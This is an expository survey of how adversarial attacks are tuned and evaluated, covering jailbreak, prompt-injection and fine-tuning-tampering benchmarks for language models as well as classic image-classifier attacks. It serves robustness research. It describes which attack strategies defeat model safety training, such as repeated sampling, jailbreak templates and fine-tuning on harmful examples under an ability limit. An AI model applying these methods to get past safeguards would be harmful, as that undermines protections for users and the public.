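*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a fresh run discards all the results from the selection stage, and that noise may have led the researcher to select a setting that isn't the best. If so, the fresh result underestimates what the best setting can achieve. An evaluator can reduce this risk by rerunning the top three settings, but reporting the best of the three new scores brings back a bias of up to 2.4 points with 300 cases.

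### Correcting for the judge

Judging the same answer several times averages out a judge's random errors. It doesn't help if the judge misreads that answer every time, so the evaluator also needs human labels for a sample of answers. Chouldechova and colleagues show how a judge's errors affect the measured rate for single attempts:

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate).

Here TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two systems each have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. A TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% would produce the first figure, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% would produce the second. They therefore recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system and attack. An evaluator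 who knows both TPR and FPR can solve the equation for the true rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the measured success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positives that are real. It also recommends collecting several positives for each request. If 30% of positives are real, one positive gives a 30% chance that the attack worked, while five independent positives give an 83% chance that it worked at least once. The gain is smaller if the judge repeats the same mistake on similar answers.

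### Confidence intervals after a search

An ordinary confidence interval for the winning score does not account for the search that produced it. For a score of 56.2% on 300 cases, the usual 95% interval runs from about 50.6% to 61.8%, which excludes the true rate of 50% in the worked example.

A simple correction divides the 5% error allowance among the 40 settings. The interval then extends 3.23 standard errors each way instead of 1.96, and runs from about 47% to 65%. This correction is cautious when the settings share test cases, because it ignores how similar their scores are. An evaluator who chooses the setting before seeing results on a separate test set doesn't need the correction.

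### How two recent papers chose their settings

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) chose all their settings on data they didn't use for testing. For HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, they used 80 prompts for validation and 320 for testing. They first tuned the settings specific to their method, then the perturbation budget, and then settings such as step size and the number of steps, keeping the best values from each phase for the next.

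This protocol prevents the choice of settings from inflating the test scores, but it doesn't guarantee the strongest attack. A greedy search can miss settings that work well only in combination. Ciosek and colleagues also selected for successes per second, which can favour a faster attack with a lower success rate. Their confidence intervals come from resampling the prompts while keeping the judge's verdicts fixed, so they don't account for the judge's errors.

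In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran a full search of 96 settings on each prompt and counted a success if any setting worked. They acknowledge that this "may overstate the strength of a single attack", so they also tested smaller searches of 1, 5, 10 or 20 settings, picked either at random or by success rate on a validation split. The table shows success rates for two defended models on one set of prompts.

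| Settings tried | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at random | 4% | 5% |
| 1, chosen on validation prompts | 58% | 6% |
| 20, at random | 39% | 19% |
| 20, chosen on validation prompts | 72% | 21% |
| All 96 | 73% | 26% |

A single setting chosen beforehand achieves most of what the full search does on the first model, but it hardly helps on the second, where most of the full search's successes depend on trying many settings.

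The full search also gives the judge 96 chances to make a mistake on each prompt. If the judge had wrongly flagged each harmless answer with an independent probability of 1%, false alarms alone would have produced a success rate of about 62%. The second model's rate was 26%, so such errors were either rarer than 1% or concentrated on a few prompts, but some of the 26% could still be false alarms.

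### What the attacker can try and see

Suppose each of 20 settings has an independent 10% chance of working on a given request. An attacker who can try them all and use whichever works succeeds 88% of the time, while one who has to commit to a single setting beforehand succeeds 10% of the time.

If an attacker runs all 20 but can't see which one worked, and has to pick one result by guessing, the success rate is again 10%. Ranking the results can raise it, up to 88% if the ranking is perfect. Some attackers don't need to know which one worked, however. A spammer can send all 20 versions of a message and profit if any of them gets through the filter.

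Chouldechova and colleagues found that published comparisons mix these cases. The study with 392 answers per prompt reported a success rate of 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one, but gave the older attack only one answer per prompt. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unmodified harmful prompts to a model 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 attacks on the same model, though with a different judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that any attack scored on its best of many tries be required to beat this kind of simple repetition.

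An attack can have the same average success rate on two models after one try but different rates after many. Suppose the average is 20% for both. On the first model, the attack has a 20% chance of working on each prompt, while on the second it always works on a fifth of the prompts and never on the rest. After 49 independent tries, the attacker has succeeded on almost every prompt with the first model but on only 20% with the second. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect when they made a model's answers more random. The one-try rate stayed near 20% over most of the range, while the best-of-49 rate rose.

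Evaluators can also report how many tries an attacker needs. *LLMail-Inject* (2025), which describes a prompt injection competition, counts each team's submissions before its first success. Teams needed an average of 89 against a text classifier and 506 against a language model judge. Each average excludes teams that never got past that defence.

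## Sweeps in tests of language model safeguards

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. Tests of these safeguards also need a budget, but ε doesn't carry over well. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), which describes a toolbox for such tests, notes that text is made of discrete tokens (words or parts of words) and that a realistic attacker can write almost anything. If a developer releases a model's weights, attackers can also change the model itself, usually by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). Researchers call such changes tampering.

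### What replaces ε

| Limit | What it restricts | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of general ability | The altered model, however the attacker produced it | Nobody, but an attacker who wants a useful model has to respect it |
| Share of harmful examples in the training data | What the attacker may train on | A company that fine-tunes models for customers |
| Fine-tuning steps, examples or tokens | Effort | Nobody, once the weights are public |
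| Queries | Effort | A company that hosts the model |
| Computation | Effort | Nobody, though the attacker has to pay for it |

The limit on lost ability is the closest equivalent of ε, because it applies to the result of the attack and stays the same however long the attacker searches. Unlike ε, it isn't a distance, since two altered models can get the same score on an ability test even if one is much further from the original weights.

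A limit on steps only indirectly restricts how much the weights can change. As with PGD, the distance they can move depends on the number and size of the steps, and the attacker chooses the size.

### Budgets from 8 steps to 10,000

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models, then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. It compared its fine-tuning budget with the largest budgets in ten earlier studies of the same kind. The last column below is the number of steps multiplied by the number of examples per step.

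| Study | Different examples | Examples per step | Steps | Examples processed, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest steps | 15 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Fewest examples | 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 |
| Most steps before *Deep Ignorance* | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Most examples before *Deep Ignorance* | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

These products of steps and examples per step are upper limits, because a study's largest values for the two may come from different runs. Even so, the ranking of the studies depends on whether one counts steps or examples. The study with 3,000 steps processed at most 3,000 examples, while the one with 500 steps may have processed 64,000.

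*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists tokens, steps, compute and effort as competing measures. It notes that defence papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, whereas tests by other researchers put the best resistance at several hundred steps. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take 313 steps, so the difference in units may explain part of the gap.

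The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* showed substantial resistance even after 10,000 attack steps, which took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. However, O'Brien and colleagues describe only one learning rate (the setting that controls step size) for these runs. A long attack at one learning rate can still miss a more effective one.

### One long run as a test of shorter budgets

In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether defences hold if the attacker keeps training. They applied six defences to four models and attacked each defended model at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs of 3,375 steps each. At 21 points in each run, they measured ability and harmfulness, which a judge model scored from 0 to 1.

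In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by 0.372 on average. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models had final harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, compared with 0.528 for the undefended model. One defence kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on a model called Zephyr, but Zephyr's ability score at release was only 0.425 with the defence, compared with 0.664 without it.

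A single run covers 21 training budgets, but its settings suit only the longest. The learning rate rises from zero over the first 337 steps, so the first 64 steps amount to about six at the full rate. An attacker who planned to stop after 64 steps would raise the rate much sooner. Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that their early measurements don't show how little training an attacker would need. Their curves may therefore overstate resistance at small budgets, although this doesn't affect the finding that resistance erodes in a long run.

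More training can also make an attack less effective. With one defence on Qwen3-8B, harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and ended at 0.241. An attacker could stop at the peak, so an evaluator should carry the best earlier result forward to larger budgets, as in the envelopes for graph networks.

### Forty trials for each model and attack

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, searched over attack settings instead of fixing them. They tested 21 open-weight models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Two of the nine kinds of tampering fine-tune the model on harmless text, and six fine-tune it on harmful examples. The ninth alters the model's internal representation of the prompt without changing the weights.

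For each model and each kind of fine-tuning, a Bayesian search ran 40 trials, varying the learning rate, prompt format and number of steps (16 to 1,024). With 21 models and eight kinds of fine-tuning, this comes to 6,720 trials. Hossain and colleagues didn't tune the ninth attack because each run takes seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning run. Its comparatively mild effect on the 7–8-billion-parameter models may therefore be partly due to its fixed settings.

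Each trial produced two scores:

- **Harmfulness** comes from StrongREJECT, a test in which a judge rates answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. An answer scores higher if it complies and is specific and convincing.
- **Ability** is accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning.

Hossain and colleagues discarded every trial that lowered the model's ability by more than 10% of its original value, then reported the most harmful of the rest. Under this rule, a model that started at 45% accuracy could fall to 40.5%.

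Under this limit, the worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning that combines harmful examples with a jailbreak prompt gave the highest score on 14 models, so an evaluator who ran only that attack would have missed the worst case on the other seven.

Most of the defences made little difference. The worst case was 0.87 with the CRL defence and 0.88 for the same model without it. TAR lowered the worst case by 0.12, but the model defended with it had an ability score of only 18% before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. The 10% limit then allows a loss of 1.8 points, or about ten questions. The standard error of a score of 18% on 560 questions is 1.6 points, so chance could easily decide whether a trial counts.

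A low harmfulness score can also mean that the model is too weak to give a useful answer. Under malicious tampering, the smallest Qwen3 base model averaged 0.76 and the 8-billion-parameter version 0.84. The two refused about equally often, but the smaller model's answers were less specific and less convincing.

In smaller searches of 30 trials, larger models were no safer. Fine-tuning on harmful examples brought Qwen3-32B to 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93.

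### Relaxing the limit on lost ability

When Hossain and colleagues relaxed the limit from 10% to 20%, harmfulness rose further, most noticeably for Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. Removing the limit often gave the highest harmfulness scores, but some of the resulting models had lost most of their ability. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B under one attack scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Such a model may comply with every request and still be of little use to an attacker.

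Whether an attack counts as a success can depend on whether the limit on relative ability loss is 10% or 20%. In one run by Zloczower and colleagues, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 while ability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a relative loss of 12.7%, which exceeds the 10% limit but not the 20% limit.

The limit also depends on which test measures ability. In the 28 cases where MMLU-Pro accuracy fell by at least 10%, scores for instruction following, conversation, mathematics and one coding test usually fell by at least 10% too. Scores on a biology test were uncorrelated with MMLU-Pro scores, so an evaluator worried about biological misuse should also limit the loss on a biology test.

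### Selecting again from the same trials

Hossain and colleagues could apply all three limits to one set of trials because every trial has a harmfulness score and an ability score. For example, a search might include these four trials, with invented numbers.

| Trial | Loss of ability | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 0.70 |
| B | 9% | 0.78 |
| C | 17% | 0.84 |
| D | 65% | 0.90 |

The evaluator reports B with a 10% limit, C with a 20% limit and D with no limit. Relaxing the limit only adds trials to choose from, so the reported harmfulness can't fall. Similarly, a minimum-norm attack produces a whole robustness curve from one set of distances.

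The weakness is that Hossain and colleagues optimised for harmfulness alone and applied the limit afterwards. The search may therefore spend most of its trials on settings similar to D. If only eight of the 40 trials stay within the 10% limit, the reported result is the best of eight. A search that penalised larger losses of ability might have found a setting with a harmfulness of 0.82 and a loss of 8%.

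Selecting again from the same trials can therefore understate the attacker's strength, most likely at the strictest limit. Separate searches at all three limits would take 120 trials per model and attack instead of 40. Adding only a short search at the strictest limit, starting from the trials that came closest to meeting it, would take fewer. If the evaluator keeps the original trials in the pool, the selected result can't get worse, but choosing among more scores adds selection bias because the scores are noisy.

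### A new search at a smaller budget

In a separate experiment, Hossain and colleagues did run new searches at two budgets. The smaller one allowed at most 64 steps, and only 2% of the training examples could be harmful. For each of three models, they followed the same procedure:

1. Find the strongest attack on the undefended model at the smaller budget.
2. Tune the defence's settings against that attack.
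3. Search for attack settings again, at both budgets, against the tuned defence.

Without the last step, the defence would face only the attack its designers had tuned it to resist.

At the smaller budget, tuning a defence called Booster cut harmfulness after the attack from 0.56 on both models to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B and 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. At the full budget, harmfulness was at least 0.82 for every model and defence in the experiment. Booster on Qwen3-8B therefore looks very effective at the smaller budget and nearly useless at the full one, even though the attack used new settings at each.

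The smaller budget changes both the number of steps and the share of harmful data, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more. The 2% limit makes sense when a company screens its customers' training data, but someone who has downloaded the weights can train entirely on harmful examples, as in the main TamperBench tests.

### Risk as a function of compute

Attacks that change only the prompt need a different measure of effort. In *Risk Under Pressure* (June 2026), Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues proposed plotting an attack's success rate against the computation it uses. They count the floating-point operations (FLOPs), or basic arithmetic steps, performed by the target model, the judge and any other model the attacker uses. A model with N parameters needs about 2·N·L FLOPs to process L tokens.

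Each attack works in steps and stops when it succeeds. For a limit of λ steps, the two coordinates of the curve are

risk(λ) = share of requests on which the attack succeeds within λ steps

compute(λ) = average FLOPs spent per request within λ steps.

Suppose each step takes 10 TFLOPs (10 trillion operations), and an attack is tried on four requests. It succeeds on the first at step 1, the second at step 2 and the third at step 4, and never succeeds on the fourth. With a limit of two steps, it succeeds on two of the four requests, so risk is 50%. The first request takes 10 TFLOPs and the others take 20 each, for an average of 17.5 TFLOPs. This average is the compute to 50% risk, one of the paper's two summary measures. The other is average efficiency, which the paper uses to measure the risk gained per unit of compute and defines as the area under the curve divided by the largest amount of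 compute.

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models with up to ten steps per attack and repeated each test with ten random seeds. One attack uses gradients to search for a suffix, one has another language model rewrite the request, and one draws on ready-made templates. The table gives the compute, in TFLOPs, needed to reach 50% risk on HarmBench, with the success rate after ten steps in brackets. It leaves out the tenth model, which they used only to test whether prompts transfer between models.

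| Model | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu3-8B, before safety training | 59.3 (100%) | 11.2 (100%) | 9.2 (100%) |
| Tulu3-8B, after training on example answers | not reached (31%) | not reached (42%) | 52.4 (50%) |
| Tulu3-8B, after preference training | 521.2 (52%) | 79.9 (75%) | 40.9 (67%) |
| Tulu3-8B, after reinforcement learning | 503.6 (54%) | 72.4 (79%) | 25.7 (90%) |
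| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B with safety training | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

Templates reach 50% risk with the least compute on all nine models, but on three of them rewriting has a higher success rate after ten steps. The best attack can therefore depend on the attacker's compute, so an evaluator should plot the envelope of all three attacks.

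The ranking of models can also change with the attack and the compute used. Under the rewriting attack, the ordinary Qwen3-4B is more robust than the safety-trained version at low compute and less robust at high compute. Under gradient search, the safety-trained version is less robust at every level of compute. When the safety-trained version was attacked with templates, the compute needed to reach 50% risk varied about fivefold between categories of harm, and was lowest for cybercrime and highest for harassment.

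Gradient search needs 20 times as much compute to reach 50% risk on Qwen2.5-7B as on Qwen2.5-0.5B, partly because each step on the larger model takes more computation. The fall in success from 99% to 73% is clearer evidence that the larger model is more resistant. With templates, the compute needed rises only 2.8-fold and success barely changes.

The absolute figures need caution because, by the paper's formula, one verdict from its judge takes about 32 TFLOPs, yet the table lists several attacks as reaching 50% risk with much less. "Not reached" means only that ten steps weren't enough. By comparison, runs of the same gradient attack averaged 250 candidate prompts in the tests for *AdversariaLLM*.

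The attacks behind these curves use fixed settings. The gradient attack tries 128 candidates at every step whatever the compute budget, though a different number might work better at small or large budgets. Ehghaghi and colleagues also didn't redesign their attacks for particular defences. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections failed against stronger adaptive attacks.

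### Finding a prompt and sampling answers

*AdversariaLLM* recommends measuring the resources an attack uses to find a prompt separately from those it uses to sample answers from the model. Its toolbox records queries, elapsed time and FLOPs for each. A single total can hide large differences between attacks, because gradient search uses almost all its resources to find the prompt, while Best-of-N puts little into prompts and samples many answers.

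Suppose one attack uses 1,000 units of compute to find a prompt that works every time, plus one unit per answer. Another needs no search but uses 500 units of sampling for each harmful answer. For one harmful answer, the first attack needs 1,001 units and the second needs 500. For ten answers to the same request, the totals are 1,010 and 5,000. An evaluator who knows only the totals for one answer would choose the second attack, which is the wrong choice for an attacker who wants ten.

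An attacker can also tune how compute is split between improving the prompt and sampling answers. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) treats an attack as a fixed amount of compute to divide between these two steps. The usual gradient attack samples one answer at the end, which takes less than 0.01% of its compute.

In one study, researchers ran five existing attacks on four models, using 100 HarmBench requests. They saved the prompt from every step, sampled many answers to each prompt and had a judge score them all. This let them calculate how well any split of compute between optimizing the prompt and sampling answers would have performed, without running the attack again. Sampling more answers raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points at equal compute, and some attacks matched their original success rate with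 about a hundredth of the compute. The models' safety ranking could also change.

Some of the gain may be false positives from the judge. The saved runs also have the same limitation as the TamperBench trials. Beyer and colleagues did not change the original prompt searches, so their results show the best way to divide compute within those runs. An attacker who planned from the start to sample many answers might choose different search settings.

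## What attack tuning means for robustness claims

Fixed attack settings can overstate robustness at budgets far from the one used for tuning, as setting C did at the small budget in the earlier worked example. They can also produce a false plateau, as ten steps of 0.01 did from ε = 0.10 upwards.

The third is a wrong ranking, which can occur when an evaluator tunes an attack on an established baseline and then runs it unchanged on a new defence. Suppose two settings leave the following invented robust accuracies at one ε.

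| Setting | Baseline | New defence |
|---|---|---|
| Short steps | 50% | 58% |
| Long steps | 53% | 41% |

If the evaluator tunes the attack only on the baseline, they select short steps and the new defence looks 8 points better. But if they tune it on each model, they select long steps for the new defence, which is then 9 points worse. Retuning at each ε doesn't prevent this error if the evaluator always tunes on the baseline. The new defence's curve could still slope downwards and lie above the baseline's at every budget, so its shape wouldn't reveal the problem.

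Default settings carry the same risk. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers have tested existing attacks and their settings only against existing defences, so there is a good chance they will work poorly against a new one.

### Logit pairing

In a well-known case, *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed defences that act on a model's logits, which are its raw class scores. Adversarial logit pairing trains a model to give similar scores to an image and an attacked copy of it. Two related methods need less compute. Clean logit pairing does the same with pairs of ordinary images, and logit squeezing discourages large scores. On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy under white-box PGD from 1.5% to 27.9%.

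Later that year, in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) searched over PGD's step size and number of steps, then added random restarts. They used ℓ∞ budgets of 76.5 levels on MNIST and 16 levels on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, with 1,000 test images per dataset.

| Dataset and defence | Default PGD | Tuned steps, one start | Tuned steps, many starts |
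|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |

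On MNIST, the default attack took 40 steps of 2.55 levels, and the tuned attack took 200 steps of 50 levels from up to 10,000 starts. On the other two datasets, the default attack took ten steps of 2 levels, and the tuned attack took 400 steps of 4 levels from up to 100 starts.

Under the default attack, logit squeezing scores 11 points above adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but under the strongest attack it scores 5 points below. On Tiny ImageNet, adversarial logit pairing goes from 6 points ahead to 13 points behind. Even without restarts, the tuned steps reversed the order on Tiny ImageNet and brought the two CIFAR-10 models within a point of each other.

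Mosbach and colleagues also used the default settings to generate training images for the adversarially trained models. On those models, the loss rose smoothly enough for short steps to work fairly well. The logit methods gave the loss many local peaks, where an attack with short steps can get stuck.

Retuning did not refute every claim. A CIFAR-10 model with adversarial logit pairing kept 10.7% robust accuracy under the strongest attack, compared with 7.3% for a model trained on equal numbers of clean and attacked images. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether this was real robustness or another effect of the distorted loss. Their results show the need to retune attacks for each model, but they used only one ε per dataset, so they could not show whether the best settings change with the budget.

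### A robot defence and its step size

The same problem still occurs. In *Median Temporal Ensembling*, Jiang (2026) tested defences for simulated robot arms against an adversarial patch, a printed-looking image that the attacker places in the camera's view. Jiang retrained the patch with different step sizes, keeping the perturbation limit, the number of passes through the training data and the random seed fixed.

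An undefended robot still put a can in a bin in 18.5% of 200 trials when attacked with the step size stated in the original attack paper. A step size five times larger cut this to 3.0%, and one 50 times larger cut it to 2.5%. The original attack was therefore much weaker than it could have been.

This changed the verdict on a defence that fine-tunes the robot's image encoder to react less to patches. Jiang measures its benefit as the share of the attack's damage that it undoes:

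share recovered = (defended success − undefended success) / (clean success − undefended success).

The robot succeeded in 98.5% of trials without an attack. Under the attack with its original step size, it succeeded in 18.5% of trials without the defence and 54.0% with it, so the defence recovered 35.5 of the 80 percentage points lost, or 44%. With the largest step size, the defended robot succeeded in 9.5% of trials, and the share recovered fell to 7.3%. On a second task, fitting a nut onto a peg, the share recovered fell from 44% to 26%.

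Jiang explains that on the can task the defence shrank the encoder's gradient to about a tenth of its size, which doesn't slow an attack that uses only the gradient's sign. But the weaker attack also used only the sign, so this can't account for the difference between the two results. The more direct explanation is that the weaker attack, which had a small step size, had not converged.

The robot predicts several moves ahead, so it has several predictions for each moment. Jiang's own defence takes their median instead of their average. Against an attack that corrupts only some camera readings, it recovered 82%, 75% and 78% of the damage when PGD took 50, 200 and 500 steps. These runs varied the number of steps but not the step size, which had mattered so much for the patch. The defence has separate support from a proof that the median stays within the range of the uncorrupted predictions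 if they are in the majority. The median gave no benefit against the patch, which shifts nearly all the predictions in the same way.

*Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) similarly concludes that earlier tests significantly overestimated the robustness of spiking networks, whose units either fire or stay silent. These units have no useful gradient, so attackers replace it with a smooth approximation. Wang and colleagues tuned the sharpness of this approximation. They also designed an attack with adaptive steps, because PGD and Auto-PGD had failed to converge even after hundreds of iterations. Since they changed both the gradient and the step rule, the overall improvement doesn't measure the effect of retuning alone.

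### What the standard checks miss

Several checks can reveal a badly tuned attack without a full search. The simplest, from Carlini and colleagues, is that an attack's success rate should never fall as ε grows. This detects an attack that breaks down at large budgets, but setting C showed that it misses a robust accuracy curve that falls steadily and is still too high. Minimum-norm attacks always pass this check because their robust accuracy curves can never rise with ε.

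With an unlimited ε, an attack should succeed 100% of the time, since it could replace the image with one from another class. This check exposes steps that are too short to cover the distance and losses whose gradients are too small for the attack to progress, but it provides little evidence about small budgets. If the step is ε/4 and pixel values run from 0 to 1, an unlimited run at ε = 1 takes steps of about 64/255, and its success doesn't show that steps of 2/255 work at ε = 8/255.

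If an attack has converged, doubling the number of steps should add few successes. Carlini and colleagues note that the number of steps an attack needs is generally proportional to ε and inversely proportional to the step size. With a step size of 1/255, an attack that converges in 100 steps at 8/255 may therefore need about 400 at 32/255, so the evaluator has to repeat the check at large budgets. The check doesn't detect steps that are too long or runs that have stopped at a poor solution, because extra steps don't fix either problem.

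*MemLoss* (2025) relies on this check at only one budget, 8/255. More steps and restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 model's robust accuracy only slightly, and the paper concludes that the model's gradients are not misleading the attack. The check alone is not enough to support this conclusion, although the paper also used AutoAttack.

A gradient attack should also beat one that doesn't use gradients. In tests by Mosbach and colleagues, the gradient-free attack SPSA beat default PGD on every defended MNIST and CIFAR-10 model, which correctly indicated that PGD needed tuning. After they tuned the steps, PGD with one start left 39.0% robust accuracy on the MNIST model with logit squeezing, compared with 54.1% for SPSA. PGD then passed this check, even though restarts would lower robust accuracy to 5.0%.

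Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues turned checks of this kind into six automatic tests in *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2022).

| Indicator | When it fires | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the program can't compute it | Use a smooth approximation for the gradient |
| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by at least 10% on average very close to the input | Average over many noisy copies |
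| Silent success | The attack found a fooling perturbation but returned a later one that fails | Return the best result |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the improvement in the loss | Use more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The perturbation fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Attack the complete defence |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails with an unlimited ε | Change the loss |

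The result of the incomplete optimisation test depends on the length of the run. Suppose the loss improves by the same amount at every step. The last ten steps account for 2% of the improvement in a 500-step run, which triggers the indicator, but only 0.5% in a 2,000-step run, which does not, although the attack is improving just as fast. In a ten-step attack, the last ten steps are the whole run, so any progress triggers the indicator.

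One test correctly flagged the attack on the defence that trains a group of models to disagree. The original ten-step attack left 48% robust accuracy, while 100 steps left none. The test did not flag the attack on defensive distillation, a method that makes a model's output probabilities so extreme that the gradient vanishes. That attack left 95% robust accuracy because it had no gradient to follow, and using raw scores instead of probabilities reduced this to 1%. The tests for unavailable gradients and unconstrained failure both detected the problem.

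Silent success, where an attack finds a fooling perturbation but fails to return it, can interfere with tuning. Pintor and colleagues found this error in the PGD code of four popular attack libraries. Long steps are more likely to carry an attack away from a fooling perturbation it has found, so an evaluator using such code may reject the step size that found the most fooling perturbations.

The indicators can also flag results that are fairly accurate. For five models from the RobustBench leaderboard, the attack with unlimited ε failed on two to five of the ten images tested, and Pintor and colleagues called all five evaluations unreliable. Yet later attacks usually lowered robust accuracy on the leaderboard's models by only about 0.1 points. A failed unlimited run is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show that the robust accuracy measured at 8/255 is far off.

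Both groups acknowledge that passing every check doesn't prove a model robust. Carlini and colleagues describe their checklist as "neither necessary nor sufficient". An attack that works moderately well on a new defence can pass all of these checks even if the evaluator tuned it on a different model. Detecting that error requires tuning the attack again on the defence itself.

### When the objective is wrong

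Tuning helps an attack maximise its loss function, which is useful only if a higher loss means the attack is closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss inconsistent when this isn't so, and point out that even an all-powerful optimiser may then fail.

Cross-entropy can have this problem. Suppose a model has three classes and two perturbations fit within the budget:

- P gives the right class a probability of 34% and each wrong class 33%. The loss is −ln 0.34 = 1.08, and the model is still right.
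- Q gives the right class 45% and one wrong class 55%. The loss is −ln 0.45 = 0.80, and the model is wrong.

An attack that maximises cross-entropy can fail even with a perfect optimiser, because the input with the highest loss may be classified correctly while another with a lower loss is misclassified. In that case, more steps, better step sizes and extra restarts only make the attack more likely to find the correctly classified input. The margin loss ranks the two inputs correctly because it compares the right class with the most likely wrong one. With ten classes, cross-entropy guarantees an error only above −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, where the right class has a probability below 0.1 and some wrong class must be more likely.

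Pintor and colleagues' tests of Auto-PGD, an attack that sets its step sizes automatically, show how much the choice of loss function can matter. The table gives robust accuracy on 100 images for each of three defences.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | DLR |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 99% | 0% |
| Detector of suspicious inputs | 3% | 68% |
| Extra class for rejected inputs | 2% | 20% |

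Neither cross-entropy nor DLR is always the better loss. Cross-entropy has no usable gradient on the distilled model. On the model with a detector, the DLR attack couldn't avoid rejection, and the DLR loss has no term for avoiding it. Tuning only the attack's steps would still leave it searching for misclassified inputs, whether or not the detector would reject them.

In *Keep It Real* (2025), Räber, Aczel and colleagues compared several attack objectives against defences that compress an image before classifying it. One objective was to make the compressed image as different as possible from its input, regardless of class. Attacks that aimed directly at misclassification worked better. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the best of these reduced a ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy to 0.24% behind JPEG compression, but to 21% behind a compressor that fills in realistic detail. They attribute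 the difference to realism, but most of their attacks took only ten steps, so a longer search might narrow it.

Changing only the optimiser and its settings is seldom enough to break an unusual defence. Among the main lessons that Tramèr and colleagues list for each of their thirteen attacks, the choice of algorithm and settings is the sole lesson only for the group of disagreeing models, while inconsistent losses appear in five cases. They also found that weak attacks can do harm during training. When designers combined their defences with adversarial training, several of the combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the training attack didn't reliably find adversarial examples.

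### Equal settings or equal tuning

Researchers who compare two attacks can give both the same settings or tune each with the same effort. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*. They attacked systems that label network traffic as malicious or harmless, using one perturbation for all traffic, and measured the share of malicious traffic that passed as harmless.

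In their main comparison, every attack took steps as long as the whole budget ε. They argue that using a separate step size for each attack would mix the quality of the attack with the quality of its tuning. In a second comparison, they tried steps of ε, ε/5, ε/10 and ε/20, as well as a schedule of shrinking steps, and used the best option for each attack. Their own attack performed best in both comparisons.

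The second result is better evidence, because the main comparison used a shared step size that suited their attack and put two rival attacks at a disadvantage. Their attack did about as well with steps of ε as with steps of ε/5, but one rival did best with steps of ε/10 and the other with shrinking steps.

The tuned comparison includes only two rival attacks, and Zhang and colleagues chose one step size for each attack across the whole range of ε, so a rival might do better with per-budget settings. Tuning the attacks equally also doesn't equalize their compute. A single update of Zhang and colleagues' attack can involve ten PGD runs of about 50 steps, followed by up to 50 more steps from each result, or about 1,000 gradient computations in total.

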